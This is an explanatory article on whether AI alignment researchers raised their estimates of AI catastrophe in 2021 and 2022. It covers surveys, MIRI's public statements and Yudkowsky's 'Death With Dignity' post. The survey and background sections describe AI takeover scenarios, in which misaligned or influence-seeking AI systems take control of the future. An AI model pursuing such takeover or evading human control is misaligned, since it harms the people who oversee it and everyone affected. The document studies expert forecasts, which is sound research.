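# Which alignment researchers raised their estimates of AI catastrophe in 2021 and 2022, and which held steady

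## What the estimates measure and how a change can be recognised

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers call a system that pursues something else misaligned. Many of them think a misaligned system far more capable than people could end human control over the future, and some have estimated the probability of that outcome or a similar one. People informally call this number "p(doom)". A more exact term is "catastrophe estimate", which means a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value.

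Well-known alignment researchers differed widely in their public statements in 2021 and 2022. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published an essay that treated survival as out of reach, which amounts to an estimate of catastrophe above roughly 90%. Four months earlier Paul Christiano, whose alignment research takes a different approach, told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

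Yudkowsky and Christiano knew each other's arguments. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, an exchange from some years before, Yudkowsky objects that he cannot see how many not-so-bright agents could combine to produce a powerful understanding, unless they are in effect running AI code that they do not understand. Christiano answers that he wants to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimisation internally, combine them in a way that increases their ability but not the danger, and repeat. Unfamiliarity with the case for pessimism therefore explains little of the gap. It is still unclear whether the pessimists had recently become more pessimistic, and whether anyone else had too.

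### Four connected groups

Most of the relevant estimates come from four groups. The first is MIRI, whose staff included Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Several of its researchers doubted that anyone could align AI without a much deeper theory of intelligence. The second is prosaic alignment researchers, including Christiano, who assume that companies will build advanced AI with methods like today's machine learning and try to make those methods safe. The third is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, whose analysts wrote long reports on AI risk. The fourth is the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are companies building AI systems.

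People and money moved between these organisations. By the end of 2021 Christiano had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, worked at his own Alignment Research Center, held a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and advised Open Philanthropy. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

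Seven months later MIRI got $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, which aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that the foundation did this despite being sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. The foundation recommended another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

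Because of these ties, agreement among the figures is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of existential-risk estimates in 2020, warned that its entries were unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked at length. If several people in one office raise their figures in the same year, it may be that one of them changed their mind and the others partly deferred.

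### Why figures differ before people disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. People also disagree about which event they are estimating. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that people use the term to mean AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, or the loss of all value in the future. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people survive. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a forum poll with 21 respondents, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom, though many researchers would call a permanent loss of control an existential catastrophe.

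Even the technical term "existential catastrophe" has no single definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches to defining it, only one of which is extinction. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, reserves the term for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains, while Bensinger would apply it even to the loss of a tenth of that potential.

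Estimates also depend on the time horizon and on what people do to reduce the risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes a questionnaire sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, which 75 answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the medians as about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, about 5% for one within 50 years, and about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent it. The highest median is five times the lowest, although the same respondents gave both. Most figures are quoted without stating whether they assume an effort to prevent catastrophe, as a commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects. Ord wrote that his figures allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make, and that they would have been substantially higher under business as usual.

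Estimates also differ in which causes they count and whether they take other people's views into account. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later joined DeepMind, gave a figure of about 5% that covered only AI systems optimising against humans. It excluded misuse, war and everything else that AI might bring about. Shah described the figure as his opinion before updating on other people's views, so it reports his personal model. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to disagreement among informed people, which usually pulls an extreme figure towards the middle.

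Christiano's 10% or 20% is an expected loss rather than a probability of failure. He multiplies that probability by the share of the future's value that failure would destroy. He told Filan that a complete failure would destroy nearly all of that value. An expected loss of 15% implies a probability of failure of about 17% if failures destroy 90% of the value on average, or 30% if many failures are partial and the average is 50%.

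Sample and answer format can affect estimates more than all of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a version of a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered the original gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before the event began, the audience's median was in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%. It is impossible to tell how much of this gap is disagreement, because the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, the answers were given as ranges rather than free numbers, and more than two years had passed.

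An invented researcher shows how far the choice of question alone can take a figure. She gives 80% to advanced AI arriving by 2070 and, if it does, 25% to a takeover. She thinks that 40% of takeovers would kill everyone. She also gives a further 20%, again if advanced AI arrives, to AI ruining the future by some other route, such as a permanent dictatorship, and she expects any of these disasters to follow quickly. Three people ask her about the risk:

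- Will an AI takeover kill everyone by 2070? 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 8%.
- Will there be an AI takeover by 2070? 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%.
- If advanced AI arrives by 2070, will it cause an existential catastrophe of any kind? 0.25 + 0.20 = 45%.

All three answers are honest, and any of them could appear in a table as her p(doom). Suppose that a year later her timelines (her expectations about when such AI will arrive) have shortened, and she puts the chance of it arriving by 2070 at 95% instead of 80%. Her second answer rises to about 24%, and her third stays at 45%. A reader who saw only the second answer would conclude that she had become more pessimistic about alignment, although only her timelines had changed.

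### The test for a change

A raised estimate is a higher figure from the same person, on a comparable question, at a later date. Shah's passes. By Aird's reading, Shah went from about 5% to about 9% in 2020 because he had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI progress jumps discontinuously. So there is one person, one question, two figures and even a reason. (It also happened before the period in which the field is supposed to have turned.)

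Several other things can look like a rise, and a change in the question is the easiest to mistake for one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano at about 50%, between Yann LeCun's 0% and Yudkowsky's almost 100%. That 50% is close to his 2023 estimate that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, soon after powerful AI. His estimate for AI takeover that year was 22%. Comparing the 50% with the 10–20% of 2021 would therefore give a misleadingly large increase.

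A first publication, meaning a figure that someone states in public for the first time, does not by itself show a change of belief, since the person may have held the view for a decade. Greater candour is similar but harder to detect. In this case, the person had a figure, or hinted at a mild one, and then stopped softening it. Bensinger argued in 2021 that high figures tend to stay private because a researcher who calls the risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it large sounds like a crackpot. If he is right, a burst of alarming numbers could come from people who had not changed their minds. Only an earlier record, such as private correspondence or a dated bet, can show whether they had.

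Sometimes people say which way their views moved but give no number. MIRI (2024), for example, described itself as having become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time. That is decent evidence of a change, since MIRI would know its own views, but it doesn't show how large the change was or what year it happened.

Small changes in an estimate deserve little weight. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2014 interview that his number "fluctuates a lot", and during the interview he raised his estimate of the chance that humanity does not survive AI from one in three to one in two. Christiano said of his 2019 figure that he would give different numbers if asked again. A shift from 10% to 15% over two years could easily be noise, unless the person says what changed.

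### The published baseline before 2021

The 20 May 2020 version of Aird's database is the best single record of estimates at that time. The best-known was Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century. Attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk had given a median of 5% for extinction through superintelligent AI by 2100, and machine-learning researchers in a survey published in 2017 also gave 5%, for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. Christiano's 2019 entry was an expected loss of about 10%. Armstrong's range was 33% to 50%. Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI and later a leading prosaic alignment researcher, said 50% in 2020. James Fodor gave the lowest estimate, 0.05% for one pathway to catastrophe, in a response to Ord intended mainly to show how strongly he disagreed.

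High estimates were already in print before 2021, and published estimates differed by as much as a factor of a thousand. People who worked on the problem typically gave a figure nearer 10%, and the median in the anonymised survey of August 2020 was the same. This match is some evidence against the idea that safety researchers in general were hiding much higher estimates. It is almost no evidence about MIRI, because only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked there. The database's unconditional AI estimates also include none from Yudkowsky or Soares, whose later statements were among the bleakest.

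### Main statements of 2021 and 2022

The list starts a month early, with an admission from MIRI that came before its public pessimism.

- December 2020: Soares writes that the research push MIRI began in 2017 has "largely failed".
- April 2021: Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy publishes a report that puts existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.
- May 2021: Bensinger surveys researchers at MIRI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university centres.
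- 8 June 2021: Clarke and colleagues publish their survey from the previous August.
- November 2021: MIRI releases *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, in which he calls the situation "incredibly grim". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across the board.) Later that month comes a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
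- 2 December 2021: Christiano's interview with Filan appears.
- 1 April 2022: Yudkowsky publishes his essay on the near-hopelessness of survival.
- May 2022: Carlsmith raises his estimate to above 10%.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky sets out his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, and Christiano replies with a list of agreements and disagreements.
- August 2022: Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy announces shorter timelines.

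## Surveys of safety researchers in 2020 and 2021

Safety researchers gave their estimates in two surveys, in August 2020 and May 2021, shortly before the pessimistic statements of late 2021. The mean answer was 23% in the first survey and about 40% in the second. Most of the difference probably comes from who answered, what the organisers asked and what form the answers could take, rather than from the field becoming much more worried within nine months.

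### The survey of May 2021

The later survey grew out of an argument on a web forum. Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticised an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI risk scenarios, quoted his own old forecast about how worried safety researchers were, and then decided to check that forecast. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reports that 44 of about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk replied, a response rate of 38%. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

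Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, but they gave different causes. One, called the research question here, gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The other, the misalignment question, gave it as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". A note explained that the research question compared our future with that of a similar world that makes a huge effort, such as having ten thousand well-coordinated researchers work on safety for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives. Someone who expects AI systems to go wrong even after such an effort should give a higher figure for misalignment than for research.

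Bensinger later broke down the answers by employer:

| Who answered | Research question: mean | Research question: median | Misalignment question: mean | Misalignment question: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 respondents | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| All other named employers (22 people) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI (also counted in the row above) | – | – | 21% | 26% |
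| No employer named (17 people) | – | – | 45% | 35% |

The mean estimate for misalignment among MIRI respondents was nearly three times that of respondents who named another employer. OpenAI respondents had the lowest mean of these groups. Nobody listed DeepMind as their affiliation, so there is no figure for its safety researchers, though some may be among the 17 people who named no employer.

The mean for the 17 who didn't name an employer is well above that of the non-MIRI staff who did. Some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. People with alarming estimates may also have preferred not to name their employer, which would fit Bensinger's view that high figures tend to stay private. The published breakdown doesn't show whether either explanation is correct.

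Individual answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% on one and 96% on the other. At least one person in the field was therefore already nearly certain of catastrophe in May 2021, six months before MIRI released its bleak discussion with Yudkowsky. In 2022, people disputed how many respondents had given answers above 80%. The respondent who answered about 2% still put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94%.

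Some of this spread comes from people reading the questions differently. One respondent answered 50% on misalignment but thought 15% was more accurate on a narrower reading, which excluded futures that fall short only because advanced AI never arrives. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the words literally. A third answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between the chance of a wonderful future that could have been even better and the chance of a destroyed world. Such differences can move one person's answer by tens of percentage points, but they can't plausibly explain the whole range from 2% to 96%.

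The 73 people who did not reply are a bigger problem. If their answers on misalignment had averaged 20%, the mean for everyone approached would have been about 28% rather than 40%. Bensinger checked whether MIRI staff were overrepresented and found only a small difference. They made up about 15% of the people approached and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Response rates were also about the same for people who received the survey early and late. Neither check shows whether people who were more worried were more likely to reply.

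### The forecast from 2017

Bensinger had made the forecast in 2017, after talking with a researcher outside MIRI. He expected at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind to assign a probability of more than 10% to the future permanently losing much of its value because researchers failed to solve one or more technical safety problems. He thought this was reasonably close to the research question.

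Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those employers, 11 (58%) gave estimates above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. Bensinger published the miss and attributed it at least partly to shifts in the field since 2017, but conceded that the original claim now looked doubtful.

If the field did shift, it became more optimistic, the opposite of what the statements of late 2021 would suggest. But nobody had surveyed these people in 2017, so the comparison sets a survey result against a guess. The result also depends heavily on the exact threshold. At least two of the five technical researchers who fell short had answered exactly 10%, so if the forecast had said "at least 10%", at least 12 of the 15 (80%) would have met it. Outside MIRI, the median answer to the research question was also 10%, so Bensinger had set his threshold where many answers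 clustered.

### The survey of August 2020

Clarke and colleagues approached a wider mix of people, including independent researchers, researchers at policy centres and staff at technical groups, and 56% replied. The respondents' median estimates of the probability of a catastrophe were 10% at any time and 5% in the next 50 years. The means were 23% and 12%, more than twice the medians, because a minority of respondents gave high estimates.

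Most of the questionnaire was about which catastrophe people expected. Respondents assumed that an AI catastrophe had happened and estimated the probability of five scenarios, with an extra option for anything else:

- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*;
- many AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
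- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic;
- someone misuses AI deliberately.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for every scenario except "other scenarios", where it was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents were also not confident in their answers. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

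The median respondent's total for the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control of some or all of the future, was 50%. Medians do not multiply exactly, but half of 10% suggests that a typical respondent in 2020 put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment near 5%. The median answer to Bensinger's misalignment question was 30%. The gap between the two surveys is therefore wider than the headline figures suggest when both are limited to roughly the same subject.

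Only one reported result from either survey concerns changes of mind. In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that this may mean only that people had come to expect some other disaster first. The answers also rely on memory, and there is no earlier figure on record to check them against. Still, the most common change reported before 2021 was a lower estimate for the scenario closest to the one MIRI would soon describe publicly.

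The survey defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions, since it was unclear whether respondents had read the definition that way.

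Clarke (2021), in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, describes this kind of failure as silent, because when a concept is vague, people answer different questions and the organisers average the answers without noticing. Readers can also misinterpret the question. Astral Codex Ten, for example, summarised the result as a probability of about 10% that unaligned AI would cause human extinction, although the question also covered misuse, war and futures in which humanity survives. Clarke also regretted not preregistering the hypotheses and the method of analysis, which matters more for the conclusions about scenarios than for the simple averages.

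### Why the averages differ

The survey with the broader definition produced the lower estimate, even though a broader definition should produce a higher one, so something other than the definitions must explain the difference.

The obvious suspect is MIRI. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in May 2021 worked there, against one of 43 in August 2020. The size of the effect is easy to work out:

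- Forty-four answers with a mean of 0.40 add up to 17.6.
- Five MIRI answers with a mean of 0.80 make up 4.0 of that.
- The other 39 answers add up to 13.6, and 13.6 ÷ 39 ≈ 0.35.

MIRI's presence explains part of the difference between the surveys, but not most of it. Leaving out MIRI lowers the mean from 40% to about 35%, which closes less than a third of the 17-point gap. If two of the people who named no employer also worked at MIRI and also averaged 80%, leaving them out too would lower the mean to about 32%, still well above the earlier survey's 23%. The 22 people who named some other employer had a median of 26%, compared with 10% in the earlier survey.

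The wording probably matters too. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds milder than an "existential catastrophe", though the organisers of both surveys meant much the same thing. One of the 2020 survey's organisers suspected that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the survey defined the term.

The answer format also differed. Respondents wrote in any number in May 2021, but in August 2020 they chose from a list of probabilities that started at 0.0001%. Clarke explains that the 2020 survey used a list because people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves. Fourteen of the 33 options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle one was 20%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. Nobody gave both formats to comparable groups,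 so the size of the effect is unknown.

MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI were on both lists. The 2020 list also included several governance and policy groups, while Bensinger's also included OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI's staff had a mean of only 21%, which lowered the later average, so their inclusion can't explain why it was higher. Leaving out the policy groups might have raised it, if their researchers were less worried than technical ones, but the published figures do not break the 2020 estimate down by employer.

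Knowing who was asking could also have led respondents to give higher figures than they privately believed. Bensinger acknowledged that some respondents had followed the forum discussion, knew that he put a high probability on AI risk, and might have leaned towards his view. He removed names before publishing the answers, but respondents who gave their names were still telling a MIRI employee what they thought.

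Michael Aird, who compiled the database of earlier estimates, had predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for the research question. The actual 30% and 20% surprised him. He doubted that people gave higher figures simply because their names would not be public, since three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from August 2020, had produced lower figures. He thought it more likely that something about the May 2021 survey either attracted worried people or encouraged higher answers. That seems right, although no single cause looks large enough to explain the difference, and the actual mixture of causes is unknown.

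Some respondents may also have become more pessimistic between the two dates, but the many differences in method could explain the surveys' different results without this.

### What a change of mind would have looked like

Both surveys are good evidence of how widely safety researchers disagreed before the pessimistic statements began. They show that MIRI's staff already had very high estimates in May 2021, so any large rise in their estimates must have begun earlier or started from a high level. Typical estimates elsewhere were between 10% and 30%, depending on the question.

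The surveys can't show which researchers changed their estimates. Each organiser asked only once, and Bensinger described his survey as a one-off. The published answers are anonymous, so nobody can match a respondent from August 2020 with one from May 2021 or with a signed statement from 2022.

Repeating the May 2021 survey a year later with the same 44 people might still have missed a rise in estimates confined to MIRI. If the average among the five MIRI respondents had risen from 80% to 95% while everyone else's estimates did not change, the overall mean would have risen by less than two percentage points, and the median would probably not have moved. If five more MIRI staff had replied, with the same original average of 80%, the mean would have risen from 40% to 44% without anyone changing their mind. Detecting a change in a small group requires tracking individuals, or at least reporting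 each employer separately with enough respondents from each.

### Later surveys

Several organisations have surveyed alignment researchers since then, but none of the surveys described here was a follow-up of the people who answered in 2020 or 2021.

In April 2023 Conjecture, an alignment company, asked its staff for the probability that failure to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Twenty-three people responded, though not all answered every question. The median estimate was 70% and the mean 59%. For AI catastrophe of any kind, including deliberate misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. The questions set no time limit. A commenter pointed out that the company's founder was extremely pessimistic and that organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leader. The survey is useful mainly as a second example, after MIRI,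 of an employer whose staff gave very high estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, selected participants differently for an exercise it ran that spring, bringing together people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, made up of only eleven people, all experts in the subject, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Although the organisers had recruited them because they were concerned, their figure was far below Conjecture's.

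Larger surveys exist, but they don't give probabilities. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, nearly all of whom the company had recruited through posts on two web forums. Respondents marked how far they agreed with a set of statements. They generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Someone can hold that view and still expect things to go well for other reasons, so it does not translate into an estimate of catastrophe.

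Comparison is also difficult because only about 40% of the alignment researchers in the same survey had been involved in the field for two years or more. Most of the others would have arrived after Yudkowsky's essay of April 2022, so they could not have changed their minds as alignment researchers in 2021. With that much turnover, the field's average opinion can change a lot even if no individual changes their mind.

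Two smaller sources are even less useful for tracking change. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who disagreed more than the interviewer expected with standard views, such as the view that misaligned AI takeover is the main threat. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, but only about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. This survey too used scales of agreement.

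The closest thing to a repeat, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, came in February 2026. It reports the answers of 59 people who were about to attend an invitation-only meeting on existential risk and agreed to share their responses. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people (15% of the group) gave 70% or more.

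That figure is two and a half times the August 2020 median but almost identical to the 26% median that staff outside MIRI gave for misalignment in May 2021, so whether it is a rise depends on the starting point. The question had also changed again. It covered extinction from any cause, not only AI, and set a deadline of 2100, which neither earlier headline question had. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and some excluded futures in which AI systems are in charge but human values still shape what happens.

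Commenters also criticised the choice of guests. One thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and complained that the organisers had given them influential memos to read before polling them. An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards one cluster of views, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much. Another critic proposed judging such a meeting by whether it invites the leading dissenters from each camp, such as Yudkowsky, and guessed that this one would score in the middle. The group's median is a reasonable guide to opinion among established leaders of the field, but it doesn't reliably show how the 2021 respondents' views developed.

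Other researchers now question the same people repeatedly, which could detect changes in individual estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of one such panel, whose questions include the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The panel consists of AI experts in general, skilled forecasters and members of the public, so it does not track alignment researchers as a group, and it began too late to record its members' beliefs in 2021.

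## What MIRI staff said, and whether they had changed their minds

Among MIRI staff, only Yudkowsky and Soares made enough public statements over the years to show whether they had become more pessimistic. Soares changed his mind at least twice and ended up roughly where he had started. By his own account, Yudkowsky once thought survival was about as likely as not and had lost nearly all of that hope by November 2021, but he hasn't said when he lost it. Most of the apparent change in 2021 and 2022 was in how openly they stated their views.

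### The "medium probability" of success

Yudkowsky used to say that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success, which sounds more hopeful than his later view. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a forum discussion from 2013, someone asked him where the estimate came from. He defined success as actually building a "friendly" AI, roughly what people now call an aligned one. He argued that a small group could make real progress because almost nobody else was working on the problem, and that it was a mistake to assume a problem must be hard because it matters. A sceptic replied that MIRI could make progress without succeeding, since it might be 80% of the way there when somebody else builds a dangerous system. Yudkowsky still gave no number, saying that he did not know how to estimate the chance of doing something that looks impossible and that people could work it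 out afterwards.

"Medium" seems to have meant any probability too large to dismiss as tiny. This usage came from arguments about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff appears to justify any expense. When the questioner asked again about two years later, MIRI's reply suggested that both 1% and 10% would count as medium. The respondent put MIRI's own odds of making early AGI designs easy to align above 1%, and guessed that humanity's chance of success was fairly low, with wide error bars.

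The phrase also described MIRI's chance of success, not humanity's. MIRI's chance of making the difference is the chance of a good future multiplied by the chance that MIRI was the reason for it, given that it happens. The sceptic in the 2013 discussion put the second number above 10% and perhaps at 50%. If a good future is 5% likely, then 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%, which is still "medium". Someone who thought catastrophe 95% likely could therefore have used the phrase in 2013, so it can't serve as a baseline.

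MIRI's staff disagreed about the odds even then. Carl Shulman, a research fellow there, objected to believing both that catastrophe was very likely and that MIRI was likely to make the difference if humanity survived. He argued that people could control AI systems that were not vastly superhuman, because designers can alter a system's desires, test copies of it and read its internal states. He reasoned that if 10 to 50 people could solve the safety problem in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 such systems running 1,200 times faster, each getting a century of thinking time per month, should solve it in less than a month. Another participant, Wei Dai, thought this risky, since people could check almost none of the work at that pace.

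Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a similar difference between colleagues. One MIRI speaker says Yudkowsky concentrated his probabilities on particular developments, while the speaker spread theirs more widely. The conversation also includes a guess that the easiest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, built very differently from a system designed for safety. MIRI's staff gave much the same reason for worry eight years later.

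Yudkowsky was pessimistic long before 2021. In 1999 he wrote that humanity had at most a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, so the figure covered more than AI and isn't comparable with anything he said later.

### Soares's estimates before 2021

In 2014, before Soares became MIRI's executive director, the Financial Times paraphrased him as saying there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, which implies about a 95% chance of failure.

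Soares then became more hopeful, according to a later account by Bensinger that Soares approved. After a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the conversations around it, Soares gave humanity a double-digit chance of success for at least a while. He was impressed by the cooperative spirit and by how well some important people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered his estimate again when the political situation got worse, and separately when he decided that those people understood the problem less well than he had thought. Bensinger gave no date for either change.

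Soares's implied estimate of failure fell from about 95% to 90% or less, then went back up. It ended up higher than in 2015 but almost the same as in 2014. Both reasons for the later rise concern people and politics rather than discoveries about how AI systems work.

### The research that did not work out

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), published that December, explains that the unpublished research Soares was most excited about had sought new foundations for AI that people could align. The research was meant to avoid gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's internal numbers by which today's systems learn. Senior staff had become more pessimistic about it as they took it further. Soares called it largely a failure, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He was uncertain why it had failed.

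In a shorter version of the update, MIRI (2020) said it was regrouping and looking for plans that might still have a chance of working. This admission was unlikely to be an appeal for money, since MIRI's finances were good and it wasn't running a fundraiser that winter.

The update gives no estimate of humanity's chances. Researchers can give up on one approach and still expect somebody else's to work, so the failure was bad news about survival only for people who already thought the other approaches were hopeless. In 2021 Yudkowsky made it clear that he was one of them.

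### The discussion of November 2021

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky answered questions from anonymous invited participants and told them that MIRI might publish parts of the conversation. When one asked what he would have researchers work on if he could direct them, he said he did not know and saw no way out through hard work alone.

Yudkowsky's remaining hope was a "miracle", by which he meant a surprise showing that he was wrong about something in a way that made the problem easier. He suggested that people could prepare for one by "trying to die with more dignity" in the future he expected. He said this almost five months before the April post made the phrase notorious. His one practical wish was for large, closed machine-learning projects staffed by people whom he or somebody else had vetted, but he thought nobody could yet run them.

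Yudkowsky was just as bleak about other people's research. He thought nearly everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless for superintelligent systems. He considered Christiano's foundational ideas all wrong, though he added that something might go right with ten more people like Christiano. He expected Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, to get far too little done, far too late. Yudkowsky gave no probability of catastrophe in these answers and did not compare his outlook with his earlier views, so they show that he was pessimistic by then but not when he became pessimistic.

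### The odds in the April 2022 post

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He argued that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to help it die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky defines dignity mathematically, as humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. The effect of one bit on the probability depends on where humanity starts:

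- From 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability rises to about 67%.
- From 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99 and the probability rises to about 2%.
- From 0.1%, the odds go from 1:999 to 2:999 and the probability rises to about 0.2%.

A graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky thought humanity was so far down the flat lower end that doubling its chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%". Counting progress in bits, or doublings of the odds, lets people see that their work has achieved something even when the probability barely moves. He accepted that enough bits would in principle add up to survival, but told readers not to expect it.

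Yudkowsky's "0%" is a figure of speech rather than a numerical estimate. The post is compatible with his putting the chance of survival at 2% or at 0.01%. By the post's own measure, those two estimates are nearly eight bits apart, while 50% and 2% are less than six bits apart.

The best evidence that Yudkowsky had changed his mind is his remark that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and had partly burned himself out. If that is right, his estimate of catastrophe rose from about 50% to well above 90%, a much larger change than Soares's. However, the remark is an undated recollection, and none of his earlier statements described here gives a figure near 50%.

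Because of the post's date, many readers wondered whether Yudkowsky meant any of it. In the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls the post a preview of what he might need to say if things ever got that desperate. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, replied that Yudkowsky had said basically all of it on other days too. Ladish accepted the strategy but found the slogan demoralising, and preferred the card-game idea that a losing player should look for the few draws that could still win. Ladish also mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

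### Bensinger's clarification

Bensinger commented under the post after checking his comment with Yudkowsky and Soares, who endorsed it. He wrote that, as far as he knew, only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. He thought the rest honestly described Yudkowsky's views, although some phrases, including "0%", were not strictly literal.

Bensinger then went through several things that readers might take the title to mean. He confirmed one of them: a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their influence over decisions, thought humanity's chance of success very low and would continue to act on that. He rejected these:

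- Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5%.
- MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of dying with dignity.
- MIRI has given up on reducing the risk.
- MIRI has made pessimism part of its identity and will not update if things improve.

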